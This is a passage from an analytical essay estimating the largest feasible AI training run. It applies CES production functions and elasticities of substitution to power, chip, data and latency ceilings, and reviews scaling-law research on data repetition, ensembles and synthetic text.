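The four-fifths assumption could still hold, because the figures cover about a year of spending and a developer could suspend other work for a few months for one huge run. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently, so the final runs' share of operations was probably higher than their share of spending. But a developer still needs some experiments. If they occupied half of the chips set aside for the run, the power and chip ceilings would both fall by half.

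### Compute as a single good

Epoch AI has also built *GATE* (2025), a large economic model of AI automation that optimizes inputs jointly. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, hardware and software research, and other capital. The planner also divides computing between training and inference (running finished models). These decisions determine the size of the largest training run.

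The planner, though, puts everything into one good called effective compute, the number of operations adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so it doesn't trade power against chips or compute against data. Epoch AI left out the supply of data and the limits on parallel computing, and acknowledges in *GATE* that ignoring data could make the forecasts too optimistic.

Bottlenecks in the supply chain appear in the model as a rising price. If the planner has computing hardware worth S and adds hardware worth I at normal prices, the cost is

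S/(χa) × [(1 + aI/S)^χ − 1]

where a sets how soon the price begins to rise and χ, which *GATE* takes to be above 2, sets how steeply. With a = 1 and χ = 3, for illustration, adding as much hardware in a year as already exists costs 2.3 times the normal price, and adding three times as much costs seven times the normal price. The only absolute ceiling on computing comes from heat. It is 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, a billion times Epoch AI's estimate for a run in 2030.

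*GATE* can therefore help a forecaster estimate the developer's budget. It can't show how much the developer would gain by trading power, chips, data and time against one another, because it doesn't include them as separate inputs.

### When the aim is capability

A developer who wanted the best model, rather than the largest run at 20 tokens per parameter, might make no synthetic data. With 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the same natural data, they could train a 75-trillion-parameter model at 6 tokens per parameter. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with both exponents at 0.35, the reducible loss (the part above E) would be 17 percent lower than in the 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP run. With the synthetic data plan, it would be 15 percent lower.

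Each synthetic token uses compute twice, once to generate and once to train on, so by this formula making data is worthwhile only when there would otherwise be fewer than about 3 tokens per parameter. The difference between the two plans is small, however, and the formula comes from models thousands of times smaller.

Capability also depends on inference compute. A model that reasons at length, or attempts a problem many times, can match one that had more training. Epoch AI derived a production function for this from two assumptions: running twice as many copies of a model doubles the output, and a developer who cuts training compute tenfold can keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by 10^s. Output is then proportional to

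I × C^s

where I is inference compute and C is training compute. If the two share a fixed total, output is greatest when training takes a share s/(1 + s).

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reaches the same rule by minimizing the compute needed for a given performance. With s = 1, a developer using 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could use 10 on each instead and get the same performance with about a fifth of the total. As the exchange rate s quadruples from 0.5 to 2, training's optimal share only doubles, from a third to two-thirds. The four-fifths share in Epoch AI's power and chip ceilings is based on this analysis, so the minimum-of-ceilings estimate already includes the result of a joint optimization.

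Estimates of the exchange rate between inference and training compute vary by task and method. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that ten times more inference compute helps about as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites a mathematics benchmark on which ten times as many attempts helped as much as five times the training compute.

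*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To match models trained with ten times as much compute, the weaker models needed 1.6 million inference tokens instead of 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. If the weaker models were also smaller, they used less compute per token, so the difference in FLOP was smaller than the difference in tokens.

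This substitution works only within limits. In the same data, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training did better at every inference budget. The curves of equal capability were roughly L-shaped, like the isoquant for bicycles. The rate of substitution also depended on the task. Of two OpenAI models released together, the larger gained five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller gained more on another benchmark.

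Planning for inference can also make the data limit tighter. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied a developer whose model attempts each question k times and succeeds if any answer is right. The developer has a training budget for 6ND and a separate inference budget for 2Nk, and minimizes

E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

At the optimum,

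αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

The last term is new. A bigger model uses more compute per attempt, which leaves room for fewer attempts, so the best N is smaller than in the original rule. Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models and found that the best ratio was far above 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained models in the recommended range, and these outperformed models trained by the original rule. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters. They also counted any right answer among the attempts as a success, which suits tasks where someone can recognise the right answer.

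If a developer chose 100 tokens per parameter for this reason, the data ceiling would fall from 6 × 10²⁸ to 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Joint optimization for capability can therefore lead to a smaller run than the minimum-of-ceilings estimate with the same supplies.

### Wrong exchange rates

An obvious objection is that an optimum is only as reliable as the trade-offs the forecaster assumes. The estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP assumed that generating a synthetic token takes as much compute as training on it. If generating it takes three times as much, the largest run is 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and if it takes ten times as much, 8 × 10²⁸. Much higher ratios have occurred. According to Epoch AI, DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, as to train it. At that ratio, the largest run would be 6.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

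The errors are also unlikely to cancel out. In a joint optimization, the developer relieves each shortage with the option that looks cheapest. When costs are uncertain, that option is more likely than the others to be underestimated. Adding possible substitutes to the model therefore tends to increase the estimated size of the run, even if the cost estimates are right on average.

Taking the smallest ceiling avoids this bias, but it also assumes an exchange rate between compute and data. Fixing the data ceiling at 6 × 10²⁸ assumes that no amount of compute can produce a useful token. The resulting estimate is accurate to within about 5 percent if the true exchange rate is near AlphaGo Zero's 100, but too low by a factor of two and a half if it is near 1.

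## Between the two: the elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent and output stays the same:

σ = d ln(x₁/x₂) / d ln(p₂/p₁)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the quantities used, and p₁ and p₂ are their prices.

σ is 0 for the bicycle workshop, because each frame needs two wheels however expensive wheels become. It is 1 for the heated house, because when fuel doubles in price relative to insulation, the ratio of insulation to fuel in the cheapest mix also doubles. Keeping the house at a given temperature requires a fixed product of fuel and insulation, so the new mix has 41 percent more insulation and 29 percent less fuel.

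### The CES function

A production function with the same σ everywhere has the form

Y = [w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + …]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. The name CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution.

Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced the function to economics in a 1961 paper on capital and labor. *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) treats it as a discovery that several people made at about the same time. *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions* (Embrey, 2019) traces the idea to a 1954 paper by Dickinson and counts at least nine versions since.

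To see why the elasticity is constant, consider a firm looking for the cheapest mix of two inputs. It adjusts the mix until the last dollar spent on each adds the same output, which happens when

(w₁/w₂) × (x₁/x₂)^(ρ−1) = p₁/p₂

Solving for the ratio of inputs gives x₁/x₂ = (w₁p₂/w₂p₁)^σ. A 1 percent change in relative prices therefore changes the ratio by σ percent, whatever the starting point.

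Three familiar production functions are special cases:

| σ | ρ | Output | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | the smallest x | Fixed proportions |
| 1 | 0 | x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … | Cobb–Douglas |
| ∞ | 1 | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … | Perfect substitutes |

In the first case, ρ is a large negative number, so the smallest input contributes by far the largest term in the brackets. In the second, the formula is undefined at ρ = 0 because the exponent is 1/ρ, but as ρ approaches 0, the logarithm of output approaches the weighted average of the logarithms of the inputs, which gives the product in the table. In the third, output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a firm can do without any one input if it has enough of another.

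A minimum-of-ceilings estimate assumes σ = 0. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy needed to run trained models, makes this assumption explicitly. It calculates how many tokens a data center can produce per second by taking the smaller of two limits, one from computing speed and one from power, and multiplying it by a utilization factor. The paper describes fixed proportions as a short-run approximation, when operators have little chance to replace one input with the other.

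Even if inputs must be used in fixed proportions at a given moment, better technology can change those proportions over time. *Position* cites measurements in which a model of about 65 billion parameters used 3.5 joules per token, and 1.2 joules once its parameters were stored as 4-bit numbers. The same power supply could then support almost three times as many tokens, without another input replacing electricity. So a forecaster who sees a company do more with the same power can't conclude that σ is high, because the technology may have improved.

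### Where the cap comes from

When σ is below 1, an input in fixed supply still limits output, however much of everything else the developer has. With σ below 1, ρ is negative, so as the other inputs grow, their terms in the brackets shrink toward zero. Only the term for the fixed input remains. If that input is x and its weight is w, output approaches

x × w^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0 the cap is x, the fixed-proportions ceiling. At σ = 0.5 it is x/w, so an input with a weight of one quarter allows four times as much output as under fixed proportions. As σ approaches 1, the cap rises without limit.

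Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses such caps to examine how much a huge supply of automated researchers could speed up AI research if compute stayed fixed. The table gives the cap for two inputs of equal weight and the effect of smaller increases. The inputs and output all start at 1, and only one input increases.

| σ | Other input doubles | Other input grows tenfold | Other input is unlimited |
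|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | no cap |

The first column shows why σ is hard to estimate. Doubling an input raises output by 40 percent at σ = 0.83 and by 41 percent at σ = 1, and few datasets are precise enough to distinguish the two. Yet output has a cap of 32 at σ = 0.83 and no cap at σ = 1. Forethought notes that estimates of σ often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, and that no one has tested the CES function over several orders of magnitude. The uncertainty is even greater for AI research, since *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ at 2.58 with one specification and −0.10 with another.

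### Four ceilings in one formula

To apply the formula to training runs, a forecaster can measure each input by the size of the run it would support. Epoch AI's headline figure for power is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and its median for chips is 9 × 10²⁹. For data and latency, the geometric midpoints of the published ranges are about 3.5 × 10³⁰ and 1.7 × 10³¹. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes the harmonic mean. In units of 10²⁹ FLOP:

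4 / (1/2 + 1/9 + 1/35 + 1/170) = 6.2

The same calculation for other values of σ gives:

| σ | Combined estimate, in FLOP | Cap set by power alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 0.1 | 2.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 × 10²⁹ |
| 0.5 | 6.2 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10²⁹ |
| 1 | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | none |
| ∞ | 5.4 × 10³⁰ | none |

Even a σ of 0.5, which most economists would call low, triples the estimate. But at that σ, if the developer lost 10 percent of the power, it would need twice as many chips to keep the run at 6.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If it lost 20 percent, no number of chips would be enough. *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* (2016) criticizes the use of CES functions in climate models partly because replacing each further unit of one input takes rapidly growing amounts of another.

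These estimates exceed the smallest ceiling because the formula treats 2 × 10²⁹ as the run that the power supply would support with the usual mix of inputs. In the formula, a developer can get a larger run from the same power by using more of everything else. The rule that no feasible run can exceed the smallest ceiling applies only when that ceiling holds whatever else the developer does.

Suppose instead that 2 × 10²⁹ really is the most the power supply could support with unlimited amounts of everything else, and that the other three figures are absolute limits too. The forecaster must then choose the weights so that each input's cap equals its ceiling, which amounts to leaving the weights out:

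1 / (1/2 + 1/9 + 1/35 + 1/170) = 1.5

With the same ceilings and σ, the estimate is now 1.5 × 10²⁹, a quarter of the earlier one and below the smallest ceiling. Epoch AI's ceilings rest on default assumptions that a developer could partly change, so they are closer to the first reading but don't fit either exactly.

### What the weights mean

In the plain CES formula, an input's weight depends on the units used to measure it as well as on its importance. Embrey gives the example of a goldsmith who uses 100 grams of gold, at $40 a gram, for each month of skilled labor, at $4,000, so half the spending goes to gold. At σ = 0.5, the weight on gold that makes this the best mix is 100/101 if gold is measured in grams and 1/10,001 if it is measured in tonnes.

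Embrey's remedy is to divide each input by its amount at a chosen baseline:

Y = A × [w₁(x₁/b₁)^ρ + w₂(x₂/b₂)^ρ + …]^(1/ρ)

where b₁ and b₂ are the baseline amounts and A is output at the baseline. The weight on gold is then one half in any unit and for any σ above 0, as long as the baseline has 100 grams of gold per month of labor. Each weight is the input's share of spending at the baseline. It is also the percentage by which output rises there if the firm gets 1 percent more of that input.

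Measuring every input in FLOP implicitly makes the baseline a balanced developer, whose power, chips, data and latency would each support a run of the same size. Equal weights imply that 1 percent more of any one input would enlarge this developer's run by a quarter of a percent, and that the developer would do best to spend as much on reducing latency as on chips. There is no evidence for either implication. The next table shows the effect of changing the weight on power, with the remaining weight split equally among the other three inputs.

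| σ | Power has 10 percent of the weight | 25 percent | 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.1 × 10²⁹ |
| 0.5 | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | 6.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.7 × 10²⁹ |
| 1 | 2.8 × 10³⁰ | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 4.8 × 10²⁹ |

The weights hardly matter when σ is close to 0. At σ = 0.5 they change the estimate fourfold, which is more than the estimate changes when σ rises from 0 to 0.5 with equal weights.

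The weights could be based on costs. Epoch AI estimates that power adds about 40 percent to the cost of the chips. If these were the only inputs, power would get 29 percent of the weight and chips 71 percent. With σ = 0.5, the estimate would then be 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, compared with 3.3 × 10²⁹ for equal weights. Power gets a low weight because it is cheap, so the formula makes a power shortage look easy to overcome, even when a grid connection takes years at any price.

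Equal weights also make the estimate depend on how many limits the forecaster lists. Removing a limit should never make the largest feasible run smaller, but removing latency, the loosest of the four, lowers the estimate at σ = 0.5 from 6.2 × 10²⁹ to 4.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At σ = 1, the estimate falls by more than half, to 8.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

### One σ for four inputs

Latency fits badly into the formula because it is a limit on speed, whereas power, chips and data are resources. A developer far from the latency limit has nothing left over to use elsewhere. Yet with σ = 1, the formula implies that raising the latency ceiling tenfold would enlarge the run by 78 percent with no more power, chips or data. It makes more sense to leave latency out of the CES function and apply it afterwards as a separate maximum.

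The other inputs differ in how well they can replace each other. Chips and power are close to fixed proportions. Parameters and training tokens are easier to exchange, with an elasticity of about 0.74 in Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula if both exponents are 0.35. Compute might replace natural text more easily still, if synthetic data works. Under the assumptions of the earlier synthetic data example, and with natural text measured by the run it would support alone, the elasticity between text and compute is

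σ = (4 − s)/(2 − s)

where s is the share of training tokens that are natural. For the developer in that example, s is 64 percent and σ is about 2.5. It would be 3 with almost no synthetic tokens and 2 with almost no natural ones, so even this pair has no constant elasticity.

Economists usually handle such differences with a nested CES function, which combines some inputs first and then combines the result with the others. *Factor-Biased Efficiency Gains from Exporting* (2024), a study of Colombian manufacturers, combines skilled and unskilled workers into a single labor input, and then combines labor with capital and materials. For a training run, the equivalent would be

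computing = [v × power^θ + (1 − v) × chips^θ]^(1/θ)

run = [w × computing^ρ + (1 − w) × data^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − θ) between power and chips, and 1/(1 − ρ) between computing and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates inputs similarly. In its model of AI progress, compute for experiments and for running models goes into improving algorithms, and data enters at a different stage, which produces capabilities.

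With an elasticity of 0.1 between power and chips, 0.5 between computing and data, and equal weights at each level, the nested formula gives 4.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is still too high, because nearly all of the increase over 2 × 10²⁹ comes from letting plentiful text make up for scarce electricity. Compute can replace text, through synthetic data, but more text can't make the chips perform more operations. If power is the scarcest input and chips need it in fixed proportions, the largest run is therefore 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP whatever the elasticity between computing and data. The formula is more reasonable when the output is capability, since a developer with plenty of text can select the best of it and get a better model from the same number of operations.

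Nesting isn't always necessary. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) estimated both a single-level and a nested function for capital, labor and energy. The single-level function gave an elasticity of 0.43. The nested one gave 0.41 between capital and labor and 0.41 between energy and the other two combined, and a statistical test could not reject the simpler form. But those inputs are broad totals, in which a shortage in one process can be offset in another, and a single training run has fewer ways to adjust.

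### No computation without energy

With equal weights and the other three ceilings unchanged, the CES formula gives impossible results at both σ = 2 and σ = 1. At σ = 2, it allows a run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP with no electricity. At σ = 1, a run needs some power, but cutting the supply 10,000-fold reduces training only tenfold.

An elasticity below 1 between energy and other inputs caps output, but *Thermodynamic constraints and the use of energy-dependent CES-production functions* (Meran, 2019) shows that the cap can still be higher than physics allows. Avoiding such results therefore requires restrictions on the other parameters too, although modelers often assume the elasticity is enough. Meran works out these restrictions for the English economy.

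The four-ceiling example has the same problem. Epoch AI's power estimate assumes chips deliver 40 percent of their peak speed. If they ran at full speed on the same electricity, the power ceiling would rise 2.5-fold, from 2 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The estimate of 6.2 × 10²⁹ at σ = 0.5 is higher than that, so reaching it would require a longer run or more efficient chips than Epoch AI assumed. To keep the cap at or below 5 × 10²⁹, power needs at least 40 percent of the weight. At 40 percent, with the other inputs sharing the rest equally, the estimate falls to 4.4 × 10²⁹.

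### The second-scarcest input

Under fixed proportions, only the scarcest input has a shadow price above zero, but if inputs can substitute for each other at all, the others have one too. The table shows how much the combined estimate rises when one ceiling goes up by 10 percent and the inputs have equal weights.

| Ceiling raised by 10 percent | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 10% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
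| Chips | 0 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Data | 0 | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Latency | 0 | 0.1% | 2.4% |

At σ = 0.5, a small percentage increase in power is worth 4.5 times as much as the same percentage increase in chips. A developer should therefore still buy more chips if adding a percent of chips costs less than about a fifth as much as adding a percent of power.

Errors in forecasting the second-scarcest input also begin to affect the estimate. If chip production turned out to be half the forecast, the chip ceiling would fall to 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The minimum-of-ceilings estimate would stay at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP because power would still be scarcer, but the CES estimate at σ = 0.5 would fall by 15 percent.

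How much the second-scarcest input matters depends on σ and on how far apart the ceilings are. When σ is 0.1 and the chip ceiling is 4.5 times the power ceiling, adding chips has practically no effect on the size of the run. At the same σ, if the chip ceiling were only 10 percent above the power ceiling, 1 percent more chips would enlarge the run by 0.3 percent. Joint planning tends to keep the two ceilings close, so the second-scarcest input can matter even when substitution is difficult.

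## How far compute can replace data

Researchers have measured the trade-off between compute and text more directly than any other in a training run, mostly by training hundreds of small models on limited text.

### The loss formula as a production function

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, often called the Chinchilla formula, gives the reducible loss as the sum of a model term and a data term:

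L − E = A/N^α + B/D^β

If the two exponents are equal, this is a CES production function in disguise. Raising both sides to the power −1/α gives

(L − E)^(−1/α) = [A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−α)]^(−1/α)

The left side grows as the loss falls, so it can stand for output. The right side is the CES formula with ρ = −α. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), the elasticity between parameters and tokens is

σ = 1/(1 + α)

Epoch AI puts the exponent at about 0.35, which makes σ about 0.74. If the exponents differ, σ varies with the mix of inputs but stays between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + β). *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) gives Hoffmann and colleagues' original exponents as 0.3392 and 0.2849, which put σ between 0.75 and 0.78.

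Because σ is below 1, a fixed amount of text limits performance however large the model is. To see where the limit lies, start from the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. With equal exponents, the model term and the data term then each make up half of the reducible loss. A developer who has only a fraction f of that text can reach the same loss with a model n times larger, where

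n^(−0.35) + f^(−0.35) = 2

Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it changes by a factor of n × f.

| Text available | Model size needed | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |
| 1/4 | 16 times | 4 times |
| 1/5 | 57 times | 11 times |
| 1/6 | 360 times | 60 times |
| 1/7 | 42,000 times | 6,000 times |

Training on 10 percent less text than the compute-optimal amount requires only 0.4 percent more compute to reach the same loss, because loss changes little near the best split between model size and data. But with less than 1/7.2 of that amount, no model is large enough to compensate, because the data term alone exceeds the original reducible loss. With the 2022 exponents, this limit is about 1/8.5.

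### A larger model on the same text

The limit of one-seventh does not contradict Epoch AI's estimate that developers could undertrain by a factor of up to 3,000 before the benefit of further scaling fell to a tenth of its usual rate. The table shows how far text can be reduced at a fixed loss, while Epoch AI estimated the benefit of adding compute to a fixed amount of text.

If a model grows k-fold while its training text stays the same, the reducible loss falls to (1 + k^(−0.35))/2 of its starting value. The gain from each further 1% of compute shrinks in proportion to k^(−0.35), so it falls to a tenth of its starting value when k is about 720. Epoch AI did not publish its calculation, but an exponent of 0.29 instead of 0.35 would put k at roughly 3,000.

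The reducible loss keeps falling, but never by more than half in total. In a balanced run, where parameters and text grow together, it falls as C^(−0.175) and has no such floor. The next table compares the two cases, with both columns given as multiples of the largest balanced run that the available text supports.

| Compute spent on the same text | Balanced run that reaches the same loss |
|---|---|
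| 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 19 |
| 3,000 | 38 |
| Unlimited | 53 |

So a developer can use 3,000 times as much compute on the same text and still gain a little by adding more, but the model will be no better than one from a balanced run 38 times the size of the original.

### Repeating the text

These calculations assume that the model trains on each token once, but developers can repeat their text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to measure the effect of repetition. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of an identical model trained on 178 billion tokens in a single pass.

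Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the loss formula with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes over the same text are then worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and the limit for any number of passes is 16 times.

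At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, training on the same data four times instead of once allows a run with 16 times as much compute, because the number of tokens and the number of parameters each grow fourfold. Epoch AI's data ceiling already accounts for about five passes, so raising it again for repetition would count the same gain twice.

The formula for D′ also leaves out overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen, for example with 44 passes, and their formula greatly underestimated the loss in such runs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest version, the penalty is

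P × R × N/U

where P is a constant that depends on the training method. The penalty grows with both the number of repetitions and the size of the model relative to its text. A developer with a fixed stock of text can spend extra compute on more passes or on a larger model, and each choice makes the other less effective.

Muennighoff and colleagues recommend putting most of the extra compute into more passes over the data, but Lovelace and colleagues find that beyond some point a larger model with fewer passes does better. In one test, Lovelace and colleagues had 500 million tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Using their new formula, they trained a model with 2.2 billion parameters for three passes, and it had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7. The model chosen with the earlier formula, which had 950 million parameters and trained for seven passes, had a perplexity of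 19.3.

### Regularization and ensembles

The penalty depends heavily on regularization, the methods that discourage a model from memorizing. The most common method is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times the usual weight decay cut the penalty by about 70 percent.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, making more passes over the data or adding parameters eventually raised the loss, and the lowest loss they reached was 3.75. With weight decay up to 30 times stronger, the loss fell steadily as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters, and they estimated that it would approach 3.43 as model size increased without limit.

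They did better still with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the loss would approach 3.17 as the number and size of the models increased. The ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

The 5.17 figure comes from extrapolating several fitted curves in succession. The best ensemble that was trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. If each model made 16 passes over the text, as the paper's rule for ensembles implies, the five together took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is 11,000 times the compute needed to train a model for a single pass over the same text at 20 tokens per parameter.

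An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, but training a single model on text it generates can avoid most of this. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models of 300 million parameters each, then trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the generated and original text. The new model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) went further, training an ensemble totalling 18 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. The ensemble matched an ordinary model trained on 1 billion tokens, ten times as much data.

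Part of the gain in such comparisons comes from better settings, which need not use extra compute. Kim and colleagues also continued training an existing model on mathematical text. With standard settings and 4 billion tokens, the model scored 30.6 percent on mathematics tests. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6 percent, slightly more than a single model trained with standard settings on 73 billion tokens. Smaller batches alone added about 4 of the 10 points, and the ensemble added about 5.

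Nobody knows whether these savings hold for the largest runs. Kim and colleagues found similar savings at every scale they tried, up to 1.6 billion tokens. A run of 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would use about 450 trillion tokens, or 280,000 times as many.

### Diffusion models and a lower elasticity

Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden words instead of predicting the next one. They seemed to tolerate repeated training data much better than ordinary models, which suggested another way to get more out of limited text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, traced most of this advantage to weak regularization in the ordinary models. With 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. Strong weight decay lowered the loss to 3.48 for the diffusion model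 and 3.42 for the ordinary one.

Hiding words helped a little when Xu and colleagues added it to well-regularized ordinary training. With 200 to 400 million tokens, it helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text.

Their experiments also cast doubt on the Chinchilla formula itself. Because the formula adds a model term to a data term, extra text should lower the loss by the same amount for small and large models. Xu and colleagues trained five sizes of model on four amounts of text, choosing the best number of passes and weight decay each time, and found that larger models gained more. They fitted a different formula, with N and U in billions:

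L = 0.306 + (39.3/N^0.80 + 92.4/U^0.70)^0.18

When fitted to the smaller amounts of text, the new formula predicted the loss for the largest amount with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula in which the effects of model size and data depend on each other. On one collection of training runs, its errors in predicting larger models were about a third of the Chinchilla formula's.

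The elasticity depends only on the inner exponents, 0.80 and 0.70, which give about 0.57. The outer exponent of 0.18 does not affect it, because combinations of N and U with the same value inside the brackets have the same loss. Xu and colleagues also fitted the formula to Kim and colleagues' models, which gives an elasticity of about 0.46. Both values are well below the Chinchilla formula's 0.74, so a larger model may be a worse substitute for text than that formula suggests.

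For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 million tokens of text, the new formula gives a loss of 3.34. Making the model infinitely large would lower the loss only to 3.30, while doubling the text would lower it to 3.10.

### Synthetic text

Making new text is another way to turn compute into data. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started with 200 million tokens of web text and had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia. Training a 300-million-parameter model on both the originals and the rewrites lowered its loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, the same improvement that 48 percent more natural text would have given. The gains had nearly stopped by the 32nd rewrite.

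The researchers got better results by splitting each document into parts, having Llama write an explanation of how each part led to the next, and inserting these explanations into the document. This helped as much as adding 80 percent more natural text would have, and the gains showed less sign of leveling off.

These synthetic tokens were much less useful than natural ones. Rewriting 164,000 documents 32 times each, at about 708 tokens per rewrite, produced 3.7 billion synthetic tokens. These replaced 96 million natural tokens, a ratio of 39 to 1. For the explanations, which were shorter, the ratio was about 14 to 1.

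The earlier example, in which a developer generates the missing text for a larger run, assumed a ratio of one. The developer needed 56 percent more text than it had, which is within the 80 percent achieved here. But the largest run in that example shrank by nearly half when generating text took ten times the assumed compute, and a ratio of 14 would probably require at least that much.

Llama was also trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so its rewrites may have passed on knowledge from outside the limited dataset. The researchers argue that this does not explain the whole gain, partly because more capable student models benefited more, but they did not train a generator on the limited dataset alone.

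In one of their 2025 experiments, Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on the 200 million tokens, generated text with it, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original tokens and the generated text. The new model's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. A developer can therefore gain something from synthetic text even when the model that generated it was trained only on the original data.

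*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) studies another use of spare compute, an extra training phase before the model sees natural text, and describes it as a competitor to regularization and ensembles. The gains from such methods may overlap, so a forecaster can't simply multiply them. In the 2026 experiments, rewriting and ensembles helped when used together, but training a model on its own output added nothing to an ensemble.

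### Tasks instead of text

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to check the answers, and a model can attempt the same task many times. Epoch AI cites AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself and matched or surpassed human experts. For language models, the best-suited subjects are programming, where tests can check whether code works, and mathematics, where a program can catch errors.

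Developers already use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. Reflection used about twice as many chip-days on reinforcement learning for its 2026 model Beam as on pretraining. This phase adds computation without any new text, and a data ceiling based on pretraining leaves it out.

The compute needed depends on how often the model succeeds. Generating a token usually takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If the developer keeps only the correct attempts and one in ten is correct, generating each kept token takes 20 FLOP per parameter. If one in a thousand is correct, it takes 2,000. These figures overstate the compute needed, because a model can also learn something from failed attempts. But it gets no correct answers from tasks it never solves and learns little from tasks it always solves, so the supply of useful tasks at the right difficulty can run short too.

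Checking generated answers is harder outside programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that where the checks are imperfect, using more compute to generate and filter answers may stop improving the data. It says the benefit of extra compute for generating an answer typically levels off after a 10- to 100-fold increase. More evidence from games and mathematics would not show how well this method replaces text about history or law.

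### Several data ceilings from one stock of text

A data ceiling depends on when the developer stops adding compute. Suppose the available text supports a balanced run of 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the low end of Epoch AI's range. If the developer insists on 20 tokens per parameter, the ceiling is that 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the developer accepts a larger model until a balanced run with half the compute would do as well, the Chinchilla formula puts the ceiling at about 10³⁰ FLOP. If the developer continues until extra compute brings a tenth of its original benefit, the ceiling is about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP.

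A forecaster can avoid choosing among these rules by estimating the loss that a given amount of compute would reach with the available text. The next table gives the size of the balanced run that would reach the same loss, first with the elasticity from the Chinchilla formula and then with the lower one from Xu and colleagues' experiments.

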